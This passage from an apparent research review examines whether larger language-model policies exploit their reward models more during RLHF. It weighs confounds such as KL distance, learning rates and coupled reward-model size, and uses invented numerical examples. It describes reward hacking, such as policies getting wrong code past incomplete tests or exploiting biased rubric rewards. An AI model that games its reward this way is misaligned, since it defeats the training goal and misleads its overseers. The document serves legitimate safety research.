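| Yao and colleagues | 2B to 32B | Formula | 235B judge | None (end of training) | None reported | Lower hacking rate |
| Beigi and colleagues | 1.5B to 14B | Incomplete tests | Complete tests | None (end of training) | – | Higher hack rate |
| Deng and colleagues | 0.6B, 4B | Tests with loopholes | Correctness of the code | Training steps | Many | No general conclusion |
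| Rafailov and colleagues | 1B to 6.9B | The policy itself | GPT-4's comparisons | KL distance | – | Less overoptimization |

Only two of these studies plot results against KL distance, and in one of them the policy also serves as its own reward model. When the proxy was a formula, larger policies often did worse in the control tasks but had lower hacking rates in the image experiment, so the kind of proxy doesn't explain the disagreement by itself.

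### Training steps and KL distance

Suppose two policies train against the same reward model and have the same gold reward at any given KL distance. The invented example below uses OpenAI's curve for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is √KL. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, gold reward peaks at a gain of about 1, when KL distance is about 16 nats. KL distance grows with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did in OpenAI's runs without a penalty, and d grows twice as fast for one policy as for the other.

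| Training step | Slower policy: KL distance | Slower policy: gold gain | Faster policy: KL distance | Faster policy: gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.85 | 16 | 1.01 |
| 300 | 9 | 0.98 | 36 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 16 | 1.01 | 64 | 0.64 |

The faster and slower policies have identical curves when plotted against KL distance, but the faster one seems to overoptimize sooner and more severely when the plot uses steps instead. It peaks at step 200 and has lost 37% of its best gain by step 400, when the slower policy peaks.

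A plot against steps can also hide a real difference. If the slower policy's gold reward peaked at only 4 nats, it would peak at step 200, the same step as the faster policy's.

In the story-writing experiment, the 8B policy peaked near step 130 and the 4B policy near step 320. If KL distance grew as in this example and both policies peaked at the same distance, the 8B policy's d must have grown about 2.5 times as fast, making its KL distance about six times the 4B policy's at any given step. That would be a large difference between policies trained with the same settings, and in the OpenAI experiment the larger policy moved more slowly. Speed alone is therefore a somewhat implausible explanation for the early peak. It remains possible, because policy size may affect speed differently under online DPO than under PPO.

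How fast a policy changes during training also depends on its reward model. Coste and colleagues found that their 1.4B policy changed more slowly when trained against a large reward model, so they doubled the length of those runs from 3,000 to 6,000 steps.

KL distances from different papers may not be comparable either. The usual estimate averages log(π/π₀) over sampled answers, but it is noisy and can be negative. Coste and colleagues instead averaged half the square of that logarithm. An answer with a logarithm of 3 counts as 3 in the usual average and 4.5 in theirs, while one with a logarithm of 10 counts as 10 and 50. Two papers could therefore report the same distance for policies that had changed by very different amounts.

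### Headroom in the proxy reward

A policy that starts with better answers often has less proxy reward left to gain, because many proxies have a maximum score, such as the score for meeting every criterion in a rubric. In the invented example below, both policies finish with a proxy reward of 95 out of 100, and a third of each policy's proxy gain is exploitation.

| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
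|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward at the start | 50 | 80 |
| Proxy reward at the end | 95 | 95 |
| Rise in proxy reward | 45 | 15 |
| Rise in gold reward | 30 | 10 |
| Proxy–gold gap | 15 | 5 |
| Exploitation as a share of proxy gain | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The stronger policy exploits the reward a third as much as the weaker one when measured by the gap, but equally when measured by the share. The exploitation rate in the medical experiment is this kind of share, and all three policies in that experiment ended with similar training rewards. If the larger policies started with higher training rewards, their gaps may have grown less even though their exploitation rates rose equally.

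Measures of decline have the opposite bias, as in the image experiment's RLOO runs, because a stronger policy has further to fall.

### The same learning rate at every size

The learning rate controls how much each update changes a policy. Raychev and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001 for all four of their policies, and Mahmoud and colleagues used 0.0000042 for all three of theirs. The same rate may suit one policy size better than another, so keeping it fixed may not be a fair control.

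If the rate is too low for the small policies, their runs could end before exploitation begins, as apparently happened with one low rate in *SimHack*. The larger policies would then look worse by comparison.

A learning rate that is too high for the larger policies could destabilize their training and lower their gold reward even without exploitation. The proxy reward helps to distinguish the two cases, since exploitation raises it and instability usually doesn't. In the story-writing run where the 4B policy overoptimized, the training judge's rating kept rising as the gold rating fell, so instability is an unlikely explanation.

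To separate size from learning rate, researchers would need to train each size at several rates and compare the policies at equal KL distances.

### Whose answers the reward model learned from

A reward model may be more accurate on answers like those in its training data. If researchers train it on a small policy's answers and then use it with policies of every size, the larger policies' answers may be unfamiliar to it from the start. The larger policies could then seem to exploit the reward more only because the reward model makes more mistakes on their answers.

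Training a new reward model on each policy's answers avoids this problem but changes the reward along with the policy. If Gao and colleagues did this, their gaps could be nearly equal because a reward model better suited to the 6B policy's answers offset that policy's stronger search.

The story-writing judges were trained on human-written Reddit stories, and the medical judge was an existing model. None was trained specifically on the policies' answers, so the reward function stayed the same at every policy size, but its accuracy may have varied. For instance, if larger policies write more like Reddit users, the story judges may have scored their stories more reliably, at least early in training.

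Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when the reward model keeps learning from new answers. They ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model labeled the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round but never disappeared.

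Training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Some of this benefit may come from having more data, because by the fourth round the combined set was four times as large as a single round's.

### Exploits beyond a small policy's reach

A small policy can look safe because it can't carry out the exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 4B Qwen3 policy trained against rewards with different biases. Once hacking began, the rate of the rewarded shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except one, in which the reward favored a tightly structured format.

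When then told directly what each bias rewarded, the policy was much worse at producing the format than the other patterns, so it probably rarely exploited the format reward because it lacked the ability. A larger policy that could write the format easily might have exploited the same reward more.

This may help explain why the image and coding experiments reached opposite results. In the image experiment, even the 2B policy could refuse a question or answer it vaguely, so a more capable policy mainly gained better ways to answer honestly. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the 1.5B policy rarely got wrong code past the tests, so a more capable policy also gained ways to exploit them.

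Researchers could ask each policy to produce the known exploits before training begins. That would show which exploits it was able to produce, but not whether it would discover them by itself.

### Experiments that change two sizes at once

Some experiments can't isolate the effect of policy size because the reward model grows with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues matched the two sizes in their summarization work. Gao and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues (2022) also scaled them together in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

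The invented proxy–gold gaps below show how this can reverse a conclusion.

| | Small reward model | Large reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Small policy | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Large policy | 2.6 | 1.3 |

With either reward model, the large policy's gap is 30% larger than the small policy's. But researchers who always match the policy's size to the reward model's would see only the gaps of 2.0 for the small pair and 1.3 for the large pair, and they would conclude that larger policies exploit their rewards less.

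Direct alignment algorithms, such as DPO with a fixed set of comparisons, always couple the policy and the reward model, because the policy's probabilities imply the reward. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes with three such algorithms and seven penalty strengths. Under the same penalties, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models.

OpenAI's policies peaked earlier when the reward model was smaller but the policy was the same size, so we would expect the 1B model's early overoptimization even if policy size had no effect.

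Rafailov and colleagues also tested how far the implied reward depended on length. They fitted the equation

log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) = γ · (length of y) + error

and calculated R², the share of the variation in the logarithm that length explains. It was clearly higher for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models. They suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features such as length.

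With a separate reward model, one could test whether a small reward model overrates length or a small policy is more likely to write long answers. In direct alignment, the same network serves as both policy and reward model, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Research that relies on small policies

If policy size hardly affects overoptimization, researchers can study it with small, cheap policies. Wolf and colleagues chose a 410-million-parameter policy to balance cost and rigor, and they cite the 2022 finding on policy size as further justification. However, their policy is about a third the size of the smaller of OpenAI's two, so they are extending the finding to a size that OpenAI didn't test.

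Coste and colleagues do not rely on the finding in this way. They used a 1.4B policy throughout, in a setup modeled on OpenAI's, and recommended that others repeat the work with larger language models. In their appendix, they cite Pan and colleagues as showing that larger policies can exploit rewards that smaller ones do not. OpenAI also used a single policy size, 1.2B, to produce its curves for reward models of different sizes.

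If policy size did matter, results from small policies would still hold for those policies, but settings based on them might not suit larger ones. Suppose a small policy's gain peaks at 16 nats, and researchers stop a larger policy there too. If the larger policy's gain follows a curve of the same form but peaks at 4 nats, the policy will keep only 61% of its best gain.

Methods for preventing overoptimization might also work less well with more capable policies. Coste and colleagues scored each answer with five reward models and, in one version, used the lowest score as the reward. Combined with a small KL penalty, this prevented overoptimization in their 1.4B policy. The method protects against an overrated answer only if at least one of the five models scores it correctly. All five learned from the same data, so a more capable policy might find answers that they all overrate. If larger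 policies instead exploited their rewards less, the method would probably bring smaller gains because there would be less overoptimization to prevent.

Even if the 2022 finding is right, the benefit of repeated RLHF may depend on policy size. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance d over k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds

βd log k

to the final gold reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. With β = 0.25 and d = 4, as in the first example, four rounds would add about 1.4. The 6B policy's smaller gain at the same peak suggests that both coefficients shrink as the policy grows. If a larger policy's coefficients were 60% as large, four rounds would add only about 0.8. The ranking of methods that Wolf and colleagues found could therefore hold for larger policies even if the methods helped them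 less.
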